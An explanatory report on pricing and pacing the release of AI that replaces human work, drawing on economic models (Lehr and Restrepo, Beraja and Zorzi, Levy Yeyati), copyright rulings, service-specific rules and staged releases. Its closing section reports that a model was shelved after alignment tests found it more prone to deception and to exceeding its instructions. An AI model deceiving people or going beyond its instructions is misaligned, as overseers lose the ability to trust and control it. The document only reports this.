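A developer might know from experiments that most buyers would choose its product over a person's work and still not know how fast to release it. Several economists have calculated the best pace under explicit assumptions. Some assume that price controls the pace, because fewer buyers switch while a product is expensive. These calculations rely on assumed costs and on data from earlier waves of automation, so they are more useful for identifying what the best pace depends on than for setting the pace for a particular product.

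### A pricing rule for a firm with three aims

*The Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) models a company that is the only seller of an AI able to do the work of one occupation without human help. Buyers cannot tell the AI's work from a person's. The company values profit, the welfare of all households, and a stable labor market, which here means that workers' pay does not fall below its earlier level. Nils Lehr works at the International Monetary Fund. Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, is at Yale and belongs to Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

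A company that wants only profit follows Lerner's rule:

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

P is the price, MC is the cost of one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which the company's sales fall when it raises its price by 1 percent. If ε is 4, a quarter of the price is profit on that unit, which is a markup of 33 percent over cost. For a company with wider aims, the rule becomes

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

When M is 1, the company behaves like any profit-seeker, and when M is 0, it sells at cost. In simplified form,

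M = 1 − μ + (μ·g + λ·s) × n/q

The weight μ measures how much the company cares about everyone's welfare. It lowers the price, because any price above cost excludes some people who would pay more than the service costs to provide. The term g is the extra value the company places on a dollar going to displaced workers rather than to an average household. It raises the price of an AI that replaces poor people's work and lowers the price of one that replaces rich people's work.

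The weight λ measures concern for stability, and it always raises the price. The term s is average pay divided by the displaced workers' pay, so losing $1,000 counts twice as much for someone who earns half as much. Lehr and Restrepo leave the benefit of cheaper products out of this term because people notice a pay cut more than lower prices. The ratio n/q is the amount of work people still do for each unit of AI work.

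### An AI that does the job at half the cost

In the main example, the AI costs half as much as a person. Lehr and Restrepo chose this figure because it implies a gain in output per worker near the top of what experiments have measured. They set the elasticity of substitution between the occupation's services and other goods at 3, a common value, so a 1 percent price cut raises total orders by about 3 percent.

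Suppose people do 1,000 jobs a month at $100 each, and the AI can do a job for $50. The most profitable price for the AI's work is about $65.70. At that price buyers order 1,000 × 0.657⁻³, or about 3,530 jobs, of which the AI does 2,530. A 1 percent price rise would cut total orders by 3 percent. The AI company would lose all of those orders because people keep doing their 1,000 jobs, so the elasticity of demand for the AI's work, ε, is 3 × 3,530/2,530, or 4.19. Under Lerner's rule, (P − MC)/P should equal 1/ε, or 0.239, which matches (65.70 − 50)/65.70. The markup over cost is 31 percent, which Lehr and Restrepo give as about 32.

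| Per month, just after release | Before AI | Most profitable price | Sold at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per job | $100 | $65.70 | $50 |
| Jobs done by people | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Jobs done by AI | 0 | 2,530 | 7,000 |
| Workers' income | $100,000 | $65,700 | $50,000 |
| AI company's profit | $0 | $39,700 | $0 |
| Buyers' gain compared with before | $0 | $65,900 | $150,000 |

The table also shows that counting the orders buyers move from people to AI can miss a loss of income. People still do all 1,000 jobs after the release, because in the model they accept the lower price at first instead of leaving. The count would be zero, although workers' income has fallen by a third. Translators whose agencies cut their rates were in a similar position.

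Lehr and Restrepo repeat the calculation for 525 US occupations and five kinds of company. A company that cares about welfare has a μ of 0.5, so it would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of public benefit. A company that cares about stability has a λ of 0.5, so it would give up $1 of profit to raise the average displaced worker's pay by $2.

| Company | What it cares about | Markup at release | Markup in the long run |
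|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximizing | Profit | About 32% | 50% |
| Utilitarian | Profit and total welfare | About 15% | 20% |
| Welfarist | The same, with more weight on poorer households | 15% for low-paid jobs, 14% for high-paid | 20% |
| Conservative | Profit and stability | Above the profit-maximizing level, most of all for low-paid jobs | 50% |
| Multi-objective | All of these | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid | 20% |

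By the formula, the conservative company's markup is about 39 percent when the displaced workers have average pay.

Every AI in this exercise replaces people equally well and at the same relative cost, so the difference between 33 and 15 percent in the last row comes entirely from workers' incomes. Two products with the same measured substitution could therefore warrant quite different prices.

Most of that difference comes from concern for stability. Extra weight on poorer households matters little, because low-paid workers do not all live in poor households. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid 5 percent of occupations, but their households average the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households have no earnings to lose. Even making these weights ten times as strong raises the markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers by only about one percentage point.

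Lehr and Restrepo also compared these motives with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. They found that the occupations most exposed to language models are neither poorer nor more costly to disrupt than others, so exposure scores don't indicate how cautious a company should be.

#### How caution fades

Lehr and Restrepo assume that workers leave a disrupted occupation at a rate of 4 percent a year. As they leave, a higher price protects fewer people, so concern for stability has less effect on the company's choice. But at that rate half of the workers are still in the occupation after 17 years, so the model's "short run" can last for much of a career. For displaced workers on average pay, the formula implies that concern for stability adds 7 percentage points to the markup at release, 6 after five years and 5 after seventeen.

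When workers leave, the AI company also faces less competition, so a company that wants only profit would start at $65.70 per job and gradually raise the price to $75. This is the opposite of starting with a high price and lowering it as people adjust.

Concern for stability also affects the markup less as the AI gets cheaper. If the AI costs a fifth as much as a person instead of half, the most profitable price is about $30, and workers' pay falls by 70 percent instead of 34 percent. Yet concern for stability adds only about 1 point to the markup, because AI already does nearly all the work and using a little less of it would hardly raise wages.

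This result depends on the model's assumption that the company counts every percentage point of lost pay equally, whether it is the first or the seventieth. Someone who thinks a 70 percent pay cut is more than twice as bad as a 34 percent one would want more caution for the cheaper AI than the formula gives.

### Does market power already slow AI down?

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a dominant AI company serves society best by not using its market power, except possibly in the very short run. A single seller already keeps AI expensive to make a profit, and the high price protects workers as a side effect. Raising the price further would mostly hurt buyers.

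In the example, suppose the company raises its price from $65.70 to $70 out of concern for workers. Workers earn about $4,300 more a month, but buyers lose about $13,800, more than three times as much, and the company gives up about $1,400 in profit. Buyers lose more because they pay the higher price on around 3,000 jobs, while workers earn it on only 1,000. For the same reason, Lehr and Restrepo reject proposals to tax AI where a few firms control it.

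The strength of this argument depends on how much demand grows when the price falls. With an elasticity of 1.5 instead of 3, the most profitable price is about $69, and buyers order only about 1,730 jobs. A small price rise then costs buyers about $1.70 for each dollar workers gain. Demand for tax returns or payroll services may grow even less.

The table shows the effect of other assumptions by applying the pricing formula to a half-price AI with an elasticity of 3, then changing one condition at a time. The last column uses the conservative company's weight of 0.5 on stability.

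| Condition | Markup, profit only | Markup, profit and stability |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, displaced workers on average pay | 31% | 39% |
| Workers earn half the average | 31% | 50% |
| Workers earn twice the average | 31% | 35% |
| Five years later, with 4% leaving each year | 34% | 40% |
| Five years later, with 20% leaving each year | 41% | 45% |
| Two suppliers | 16% | 20% |
| Five suppliers | 6% | 9% |
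| Very many suppliers | 0% | 2% |

Low pay among displaced workers increases caution the most. If they earn a third of the average, λ·s reaches 1.5 and the formula sets initial sales to zero, so a company that would otherwise release the product slowly withholds it. The same happens with workers on average pay if the company triples its weight on stability, so a moderate difference in values can determine whether a product is released slowly or withheld.

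Competition most directly weakens the market-power argument. With five suppliers, the price is already close to cost, so buyers gain little from further cuts, and stability becomes the main reason to depart from the market price. Even so, stability justifies only a small extra markup for workers on average pay.

The rows with several suppliers also assume that all of them are equally cautious. If only one raised its price, its customers would go to the others and workers would gain very little. Once hackers had published NovelAI's image model, no seller could have slowed its spread by holding back.

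Lehr and Restrepo also consider a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the supply of AI and values profit only for what it adds to the owners' welfare. They report that a planner who weighted welfare and stability equally would set a markup of 7 percent on AI that replaces low-paid workers, less than 1 percent on AI that replaces high-paid workers, and no markup in the long run. A well-meaning company would still charge more than the planner.

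The 7 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The multi-objective company's 33 percent markup implies that λ·s is about 1.3 for the lowest-paid jobs. The planner's formula divides λ by μ, which doubles this to about 2.7, far above the level at which sales stop. Under the published formulas, the planner would therefore hold back AI for these jobs at first. The markup is 7 percent only if λ is not divided by μ. If this reading is right, the conclusion that slower release mostly hurts buyers holds for most occupations, but not for the lowest-paid ones in the first years.

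### Taxing a technology or holding it back

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024), supports going slower. Lehr and Restrepo calculate the best temporary tax on a new technology that replaces workers in some occupations. They assume that many competing firms supply the technology at cost, so no monopoly markup is slowing its adoption. This difference in assumptions explains most of the disagreement between the two papers.

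If the technology affects a single occupation, and leaving aside effects on other workers, the best tax rate is roughly

τ = (W/K) × v × e

The tax should be (W/K) × v × e, where W is the wages people still earn in the affected jobs, K is spending on the technology, v is the proportion by which a dollar is worth more to affected workers than to the average person, and e is the percentage fall in their wages when use of the technology grows by 1 percent. If wages are twice the spending on the technology, a dollar is worth 20 percent more to the affected workers, and e is 0.2, the tax should be 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 percent. As workers leave these jobs, W shrinks, and the tax falls to zero.

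Lehr and Restrepo applied the full version of the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States, such as clerical and production work. People who held such jobs in 1985 had earnings growth about 16 percent lower by 2007 than comparable workers. The model reproduces those losses if workers leave affected jobs at a rate of only 2.7 percent a year. Generational turnover adds another 2 percent a year, as new workers start their careers elsewhere.

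The best tax starts at 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks, and declines over time. Without it, workers in affected jobs lose 1 to 3 percent in lifetime welfare, while everyone else gains 8 percent. The tax raises affected workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2.

The monopoly markup of 31 percent is well above this range, which supports the claim that a dominant company already deploys slowly enough. In the pricing model, the markup falls to 16 percent with two suppliers and 6 percent with five. The comparison is rough because the two papers study different jobs, but it suggests that market power stops slowing deployment enough somewhere between two and five competitors.

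Worker mobility makes a large difference too. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which cut its import tariffs within about two years of starting to open to trade in 1990. About 3 percent of workers in the protected industries moved each year, and the rapid cut would have been right only if about 20 percent had.

Help for workers can change how quickly they switch jobs. If higher wages in an affected job persuade people to stay, the government should lower the tax on the technology sooner, and in some cases should later subsidize the technology to encourage people to leave. Existing income taxes and benefits already replace part of the lost income, so the best tax is smaller and ends sooner.

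#### Why withholding costs more than a tax

The most relevant result for release decisions is that taxing a technology has different effects from slowing its improvement. A small tax changes only the choices of firms that were nearly indifferent between workers and the technology, so it wastes little, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower technical progress makes every firm that uses the technology less productive and raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if the machines that automated routine jobs had improved half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax in place.

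Withholding an AI capability resembles slowing progress, while charging a high initial price resembles a tax. But the extra revenue from a high price goes to the developer's owners unless the company shares it. A tax and a markup of equal size therefore slow a product's adoption equally but distribute the gains very differently.

Delay can still be right when people know about it in advance. Where workers can save, the best policy in the model fully shields them from the technology for the first four to five years, so that they can build up savings and start moving to other work. This works like an announcement that the technology will arrive later. Some producers on the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied left in the six months between the announcement and the launch, but that is much shorter than the four to five years in the model.

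### Workers who cannot borrow

The case for a tax in *Optimal Gradualism* depends on valuing a dollar more when it goes to workers who have lost income. By contrast, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that slowing automation can be efficient even for a government with no preference for equality.

One argument for slower automation combines slow job changes with limited credit. Displaced workers earn less at first and more once they have found or trained for a new job. They would like to borrow against the later income, but lenders often refuse. Slower automation gives them more income now in exchange for less later. Suppose a displaced clerk would accept that trade at an interest rate of 20 percent, while firms plan their investments at 5 percent. Firms then automate too early because they ignore how much more the clerk needs the money in the first years.

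In principle, a government could tax automation and fund retraining in a way that leaves displaced workers better off and nobody worse off. Beraja and Zorzi estimate what a tax alone would do in a model fitted to US data since 1980. The best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and reaches zero around year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to reach its halfway point instead of 16.

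| Group | Change in welfare from the best tax |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| New generations | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

The overall gain is modest. The working paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), estimated it at 4 percent, twenty times the later figure. The direction of the result did not change, but such a large revision to one model is a good reason to treat the size of any of these estimates with caution.

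If displaced workers had enough savings or credit, this reason for slowing down would disappear. Manning and Aguirre's index of workers' capacity to adapt includes savings, so it covers part of what a developer would need to know. Governments could also pay workers directly. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a government would have to give the average automated worker about $20,000 to match what the tax does for them. That would cost far more than the United States now budgets for workers displaced by trade. Slowing down is attractive partly because it costs the government little, though other workers pay for it.

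### When displaced workers give up

None of the models described so far allows workers to give up on finding a job. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this possibility. It holds the eventual amount of automation fixed and changes only its speed.

Automation follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. If it eventually displaces a share i of the workforce and its speed is κ, displacement peaks at i·κ/4 a year. With i = 20 percent, the worst year displaces 2 percent of the workforce at κ = 0.4 and 4 percent at κ = 0.8, although the eventual total is still 20 percent.

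Displaced workers either retrain or leave the labor force for good. If 10 percent of those still out of work retrain each year and 5 percent give up, two thirds eventually find new work. If crowding and falling wages raise the share who give up to 10 percent a year, only half find new work. Faster automation therefore leaves more people permanently without work, even when the economy ends up equally automated.

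Wages can be a misleading measure of this loss. In Levy Yeyati's numerical example, people in the remaining occupations earn less under fast automation for about 33 years and then earn more, because fewer workers have joined them. Their wages end about 5 points higher, while employment in those occupations ends 8 points lower. A government that looked only at average pay at that stage would conclude that the fast path was better.

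Levy Yeyati finds that the best speed is below the speed firms choose, because a firm that automates ignores the crowding it causes, the people who never return and the lower wages of workers already in the remaining occupations. The best speed changes with conditions:

| Change | Best speed of adoption |
|---|---|
| More of the workforce faces displacement | Slower |
| Permanent exit does more harm | Slower |
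| Wages fall more steeply as retrained workers arrive | Slower |
| Retraining improves | Faster |
| Firms create new tasks more quickly | Faster |

Here, better retraining makes a faster release safe, whereas governments often treat slowing technology and helping workers as alternatives. Employers could also retrain some of their displaced staff, which would keep those workers out of the retraining queue.

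Levy Yeyati assumes some of the most important steps without demonstrating them. A moderate speed is best only if workers' permanent exit from the labor force does enough harm, and Levy Yeyati sets the harm above that threshold. The model also assumes that workers who give up never return, which is too strong, although the older telephone operators were still less likely to be working a decade after the switch to dialing. The main version leaves out the extra demand for workers that higher output brings, which exaggerates the fall in wages and therefore the case for slowing down.

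The treatment of retraining may have the opposite bias. Levy Yeyati describes retraining capacity as limited, but in the model the number of people who retrain each year grows in proportion to the number waiting, and crowding does harm only by making people give up sooner. If training centers had a fixed number of places, a rush of displaced workers would do more damage, and the case for spreading out releases would be stronger.

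### When slowing down stops helping

All these models take the technology as given. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, instead ask which innovations are good for workers. They argue that the answer depends on how far the technology complements labor, how much the affected workers earn compared with others, and what share of the cost of the goods involved goes to labor.

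Market substitution mostly concerns complementarity. Relative income is the factor that separated low-paid from high-paid jobs in the pricing model. The labor share affects how much of a change in demand for a product reaches workers. If wages make up 80 percent of the cost of one service and 10 percent of another, the same loss of sales reduces labor income far more in the first.

Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology brings larger benefits where the safety net works badly. This agrees with the two papers by Lehr and Restrepo, in which redistribution through taxes reduces the need for caution. It could therefore be best to release the same AI product slowly in a country with little unemployment insurance and quickly in a country that replaces most lost income. A developer that sells worldwide at one price cannot do both.

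As AI improves and people's work becomes less valuable, the benefits of steering technology grow at first. Beyond a critical point they shrink, and the best policy moves toward redistributing income. Steering technology to protect wages does not help much once work earns little, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect steering to focus more on human well-being than on workers' productivity.

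## Laws and contracts that already turn on replacement

Several US laws and contracts treat a product differently when it replaces a person's work. Copyright law has the most detailed test, because judges must decide whether copying a work reduces its owner's sales. Other rules cover a single service, such as medical translation or acting. Two states' bans on self-service gasoline lasted long enough for economists to estimate what they cost.

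### The market test in copyright law

US copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the original's potential market. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the only harm that counts under the fourth factor is market substitution, which in copyright means people take the new work in place of the old one. A harsh review may ruin a novel's sales, but people don't read it instead of the novel, so the author has no claim for that loss.

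In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied the fourth fair use factor to AI training and disagreed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* reports that he concluded the training led to no outputs that would harm the market for the originals. Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v. Anthropic* reports that he likened the authors' fear of a wave of competing books to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated copies differently because each one had displaced a sale. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over them.

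Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time, which a child who learns to write cannot do. He expected AI companies to lose many such cases, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Meta won this one because the thirteen authors who sued had brought almost no evidence of harm to their sales.

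Chhabria considered three ways in which training a model might harm authors. The model might reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get more than 50 words of any book out of Meta's Llama models. The authors might lose license fees for training data, but Chhabria refused to count those, because anyone who copies without permission has failed to pay a fee and the copyright owner would win every time. The third was market dilution, in which people use a model to produce so many competing works that the originals sell fewer copies, even though the new works copy none of the originals' text.

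Chhabria expected dilution to affect authors unevenly. AI books would hardly hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. News articles, gardening guides and typical romance novels seemed vulnerable, and memoirs less so, because people read a memoir for the person who wrote it.

#### The missing evidence

A measure of market substitution compares sales with and without language models, but copyright law needs to isolate the effect of the copying. Chhabria held that a court should compare the world as it is with one where developers had not trained on copyrighted books. Suppose a romance novelist would sell 1,000 copies a month if there were no language models, 880 if models were trained only on licensed books and books out of copyright, and 800 with models trained on everything. Market substitution is 20 percent, but the copying accounts for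 only 80 of the 200 lost sales, or 8 percent of the original total.

The authors' expert mentioned reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon. Chhabria found that the reports left four questions unanswered, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Evidence that could help answer it |
|---|---|
| Can Llama write such books, or will it soon? | Tests of Llama on book-length writing |
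| Do AI-written books compete with these authors' books? | Data on what readers of each genre buy |
| How many sales do they take? | Sales before and after, in genres with many and few AI books |
| How much of the loss comes from training on copyrighted books? | A comparison of models trained with and without them |

Answering the third question requires something close to a diversion ratio, and the study of a stock-image site shows that researchers can measure such effects. But sales of human-made images on that site fell because of many different AI models, so a similar study of books would not answer the first or last question.

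Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books, but the testimony covered only the period shortly after release, which would miss readers who changed their habits slowly. Meta had to prove that its copying was fair. But once it had offered some evidence of no harm, the authors needed evidence of their own, and Judge Chhabria would not infer the harm without it. An appeals court had inferred lost sales in an earlier case against the Internet Archive because readers could download whole books for free. To infer them here, a judge would have to assume that people use Llama to write books, that readers buy those books instead of these authors' books, and that copyrighted training data made the AI books noticeably better.

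Chhabria points out that a developer that loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a license instead of withdrawing its model. Copyright therefore works more like a tax on AI than a delayed release, and the money goes only to people whose work the developer copied. An illustrator whose pictures were never in the training data could lose every client to AI and have no copyright claim.

#### Later rulings

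In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had used legal summaries from the research service Westlaw to train a search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The tool found passages in court opinions and did not write anything, so the court did not need to decide whether market dilution counts.

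The evidence of direct competition in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) was unusually clear. ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A regulator assessing market substitution would want the same kind of evidence, but it existed only because ROSS was already on sale.

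The lower court had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Westlaw's owner used the data that way itself, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Chhabria refused to count that kind of loss, so judges disagree about what the relevant market is as well as how to measure it. ROSS had until November 3, 2026, to ask for a rehearing (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026). It also reportedly planned to ask the Supreme Court to review the case (company statement cited in PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

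The largest dispute over dilution is in New York, where news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), outside groups and individuals filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution. Kang works for Authors Alliance, which argues that dilution is "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise argues that the author of the *Bridgerton* novels has no right to keep rival romances off the market. On the other side, entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre novelists worry about being replaced on Amazon.

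In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that individual copyrights are poorly suited to addressing speculative harm to authors as a group, but accepts that indirect substitution may count in some circumstances, given evidence about particular works. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, puts more weight on license fees and argues that a robust market for AI training licenses already exists.

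The authors in the New York case had a study of lost sales that addresses the gap in *Kadrey*. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examines the full text of books sold on Amazon to detect AI writing and measures how the AI titles affect the books around them. But in October Judge Sidney Stein barred the authors from relying on it. They did not object, having already said they would no longer use it. OpenAI and Microsoft had alleged that the authors' lawyers funded the paper, but the suing authors and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations. According to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026), the order does not settle that dispute or reject other evidence of market harm.

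A California judge is hearing a similar case that music publishers brought against Anthropic over song lyrics. In October 2026 the judge appeared open to the argument that training on lyrics is fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, the judge complained about unclear answers on which AI outputs were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

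### Translation, therapy and prescriptions

Rules for individual services specify which work a person must do, regardless of lost sales, usually because a mistake could hurt someone.

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on machine translation under the section of the Affordable Care Act that prohibits discrimination. Hospitals, insurers and other health programs that receive federal money must have a qualified human translator review machine-translated text when it is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, technical or figurative language. Surgical instructions would need review, but a cafeteria menu probably would not. President Trump revoked an older executive order on language access in 2025, but the health rule is based on the statute, not that order.

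The rule keeps a translator involved, but a hospital that used to pay for a full translation can pay for post-editing instead, with no minimum rate. The rule protects patients from unchecked errors, though translators could still lose much of their income.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect emotions. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

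Illinois allows AI as a complement to therapists and bans it as a substitute. Some people who would use a therapy chatbot would otherwise see a therapist, while others would get no help because they cannot afford it or find an opening. The ban protects the first group if the chatbot is worse than a therapist, but it protects the second group only if the chatbot is worse than no help. It is also unclear how far the law covers general chatbots, which many people use to discuss their mental health even though companies do not advertise them as therapy.

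In October 2026, Utah began a staged pilot that allows an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of drugs applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

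How much each stage can show depends on the number of patients. If the AI makes no serious mistake with the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the limit is about 0.6 percent, which may be low enough for acne creams but not for drugs that can kill.

Doctors do less of the work at each stage, so Utah is deliberately moving from augmentation to automation. The checks measure safety, not how many patients would otherwise have paid for a visit. The AI could pass every check while dermatologists lose a large share of their simplest appointments.

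### Film and television contracts

Actors and screenwriters won limits on AI through strikes in 2023. Their unions, SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America, each signed a contract with the major studios. The writers' contract was due to expire in May 2026 and the actors' in June, and later versions may have changed the details.

The actors' contract requires a producer to notify the union and bargain over payment if it plans to use a synthetic performer in place of someone it would have hired under the contract. A synthetic performer is a computer-generated character that is not based on a particular actor. The rule does not ban synthetic performers, and the union must be able to argue that the producer would otherwise have hired a person. That may be easy for a speaking role in a sitcom, but for a crowd of thousands in a fantasy film, the producer could reply that it would never have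 hired that many people.

A different rule applies to digital replicas, which are copies of a real actor's voice or likeness. The actor must consent. If a producer makes a replica during a job and uses it for new scenes, the producer must pay the actor for the days it would have taken to film those scenes in person. The producer therefore pays as much in wages for the replica as for the work it replaces, though the replica may still save money on sets and travel.

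The writers' 2023 contract guards against the kind of pay cut that came with post-editing in translation. AI text does not count as existing material when a studio calculates a screenwriter's pay or credit, so a writer who receives a ChatGPT draft earns the same minimum as one who starts from nothing. Studios must disclose when text they supply is AI-generated, and they cannot require a writer to use AI.

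These rules bind only the companies that signed the contracts. A YouTube producer or advertiser that hasn't signed one can replace writers and actors without telling anyone. The rules also depend on a union strong enough to stop production, and few freelancers have one.

### The bans on self-service gasoline

New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949 and Oregon followed in 1951, both citing safety. Few rules have lasted so long while keeping people in a job that customers could easily do themselves. Oregon expanded self-service in its rural counties in 2018. In 2023 it allowed stations in the rest of the state to make up to half of their pumps self-service, as long as they charge the same price at every pump.

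Data from other states give a rough idea of how many jobs the bans preserved. In *Customer-Employee Substitution*, the economists Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017) found that US self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump from 1977 to 1992. Self-service stations still needed someone to take payments, which limited the reduction.

The economist Vitor Melo estimated that Oregon's 2018 change lowered gas prices by about 4 cents a gallon in the counties that gained self-service. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year would save about $20. If drivers across a state buy 4 billion gallons a year and a ban adds 4 cents to the price of each, they pay an extra $160 million. That works out to $20,000 a year per job if the ban keeps 8,000 jobs, or about $53,000 if it keeps 3,000. The higher figure is probably more than an attendant earns, so in that case drivers could save money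 by paying the attendants' wages directly.

That calculation leaves out what drivers get for the extra 4 cents. They can stay in the car when it rains, and some disabled drivers need the help. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, about three quarters of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone pump their gas. But stations could offer both, as many in Oregon now do, so that preference is not a reason to ban self-service.

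### Protecting buyers or protecting incumbents

Critics object that rules of this kind mostly protect people who already sell a service, at the expense of buyers. An attendant's whole wage is at stake, compared with about $20 a year for a driver, so attendants and their employers have far more reason to lobby for such rules than drivers have to lobby against them. New Jersey's ban followed a price war in which a Hackensack station owner began selling cheap self-service gasoline and competing stations pressed for a law against it.

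The motive for restricting a substitute can be mixed even when the danger is real. When Illinois's licensing agency announced the therapy law, it said the law would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, ROSS first asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. Thomson Reuters had a legitimate copyright claim to its own work, which it could also use to hinder a competitor.

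One reply is that some rules protect buyers who cannot judge quality. A patient who reads only Vietnamese cannot compare a translated consent form with the English original, and a mistake may do serious harm. This argument is much weaker for gasoline, because a driver can see whether the tank is full. Therapy falls in between, because clients can tell whether they feel better but may not recognize bad advice.

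The other reply is that the rules give workers time to adjust, but this requires the protection to end. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the best tax on a new technology falls to zero as workers leave the affected jobs. New Jersey has banned self-service gas for more than 75 years, so the attendants it protects today took the job long after self-service was possible. The ban has helped preserve the occupation instead of helping people leave it. The Hollywood contracts, by contrast, require both sides to reconsider the rules every few years, and Utah's oversight loosens as evidence accumulates.

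The federal translation rule has no such schedule, but hospitals could test whether it is still needed by having bilingual doctors compare errors in machine translations, with and without human review, and in ordinary human translations. If the reviews stopped catching dangerous mistakes, the rule would still protect translators' work but would no longer protect patients.

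## How release decisions are made and what a substitution rule would need

The laws and contracts that protect therapists, translators and actors apply to whoever would replace them with AI, but none of them sets the date when a developer may start selling a model. Developers choose that date themselves, and since 2019 several have released their models in stages.

### Opening a model in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It worried that people would use the largest to write spam, fake news and impersonations. It published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. In between, it gave outside researchers the larger versions so that they could test, for example, whether readers found the text credible. In August, before OpenAI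 released the largest version, two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of it, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

DALL·E 2 went through more steps and combined most of the tools that developers still use.

| 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| April | A few hundred trusted users, including artists and researchers | No commercial use; no uploads of realistic faces |
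| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from a waiting list | The same |
| July | Up to a million people from the waiting list, by invitation | Users may sell the pictures; some free prompts each month, then $15 for 115 |
| September | Almost anyone | Users may edit pictures of real faces |

At the first step, OpenAI published an account of the risks. It warned that cheaper photo editing and stock pictures could displace designers, photographers, models, editors and artists, but added that the tool might make new kinds of art possible. When OpenAI widened access, though, it pointed to how well its safeguards were working. In May it reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the pictures that users downloaded or shared, but it published no similar figure for lost commissions.

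Of OpenAI's release controls, the ban on commercial use came closest to limiting market substitution. A waiting list delays hobbyists and advertising agencies alike, while a ban on commercial use mainly affects pictures that somebody might have paid an illustrator for. OpenAI lifted the ban after 15 weeks, and four pictures then cost 13 cents, too little to deter any client.

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. Five weeks later OpenAI ended the waiting list for its own image generator, DALL-E 2. This timing does not prove that competition cut OpenAI's staged release short, but a longer one would have done very little to protect illustrators, because Stable Diffusion was already available.

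### What stopped releases in 2026

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

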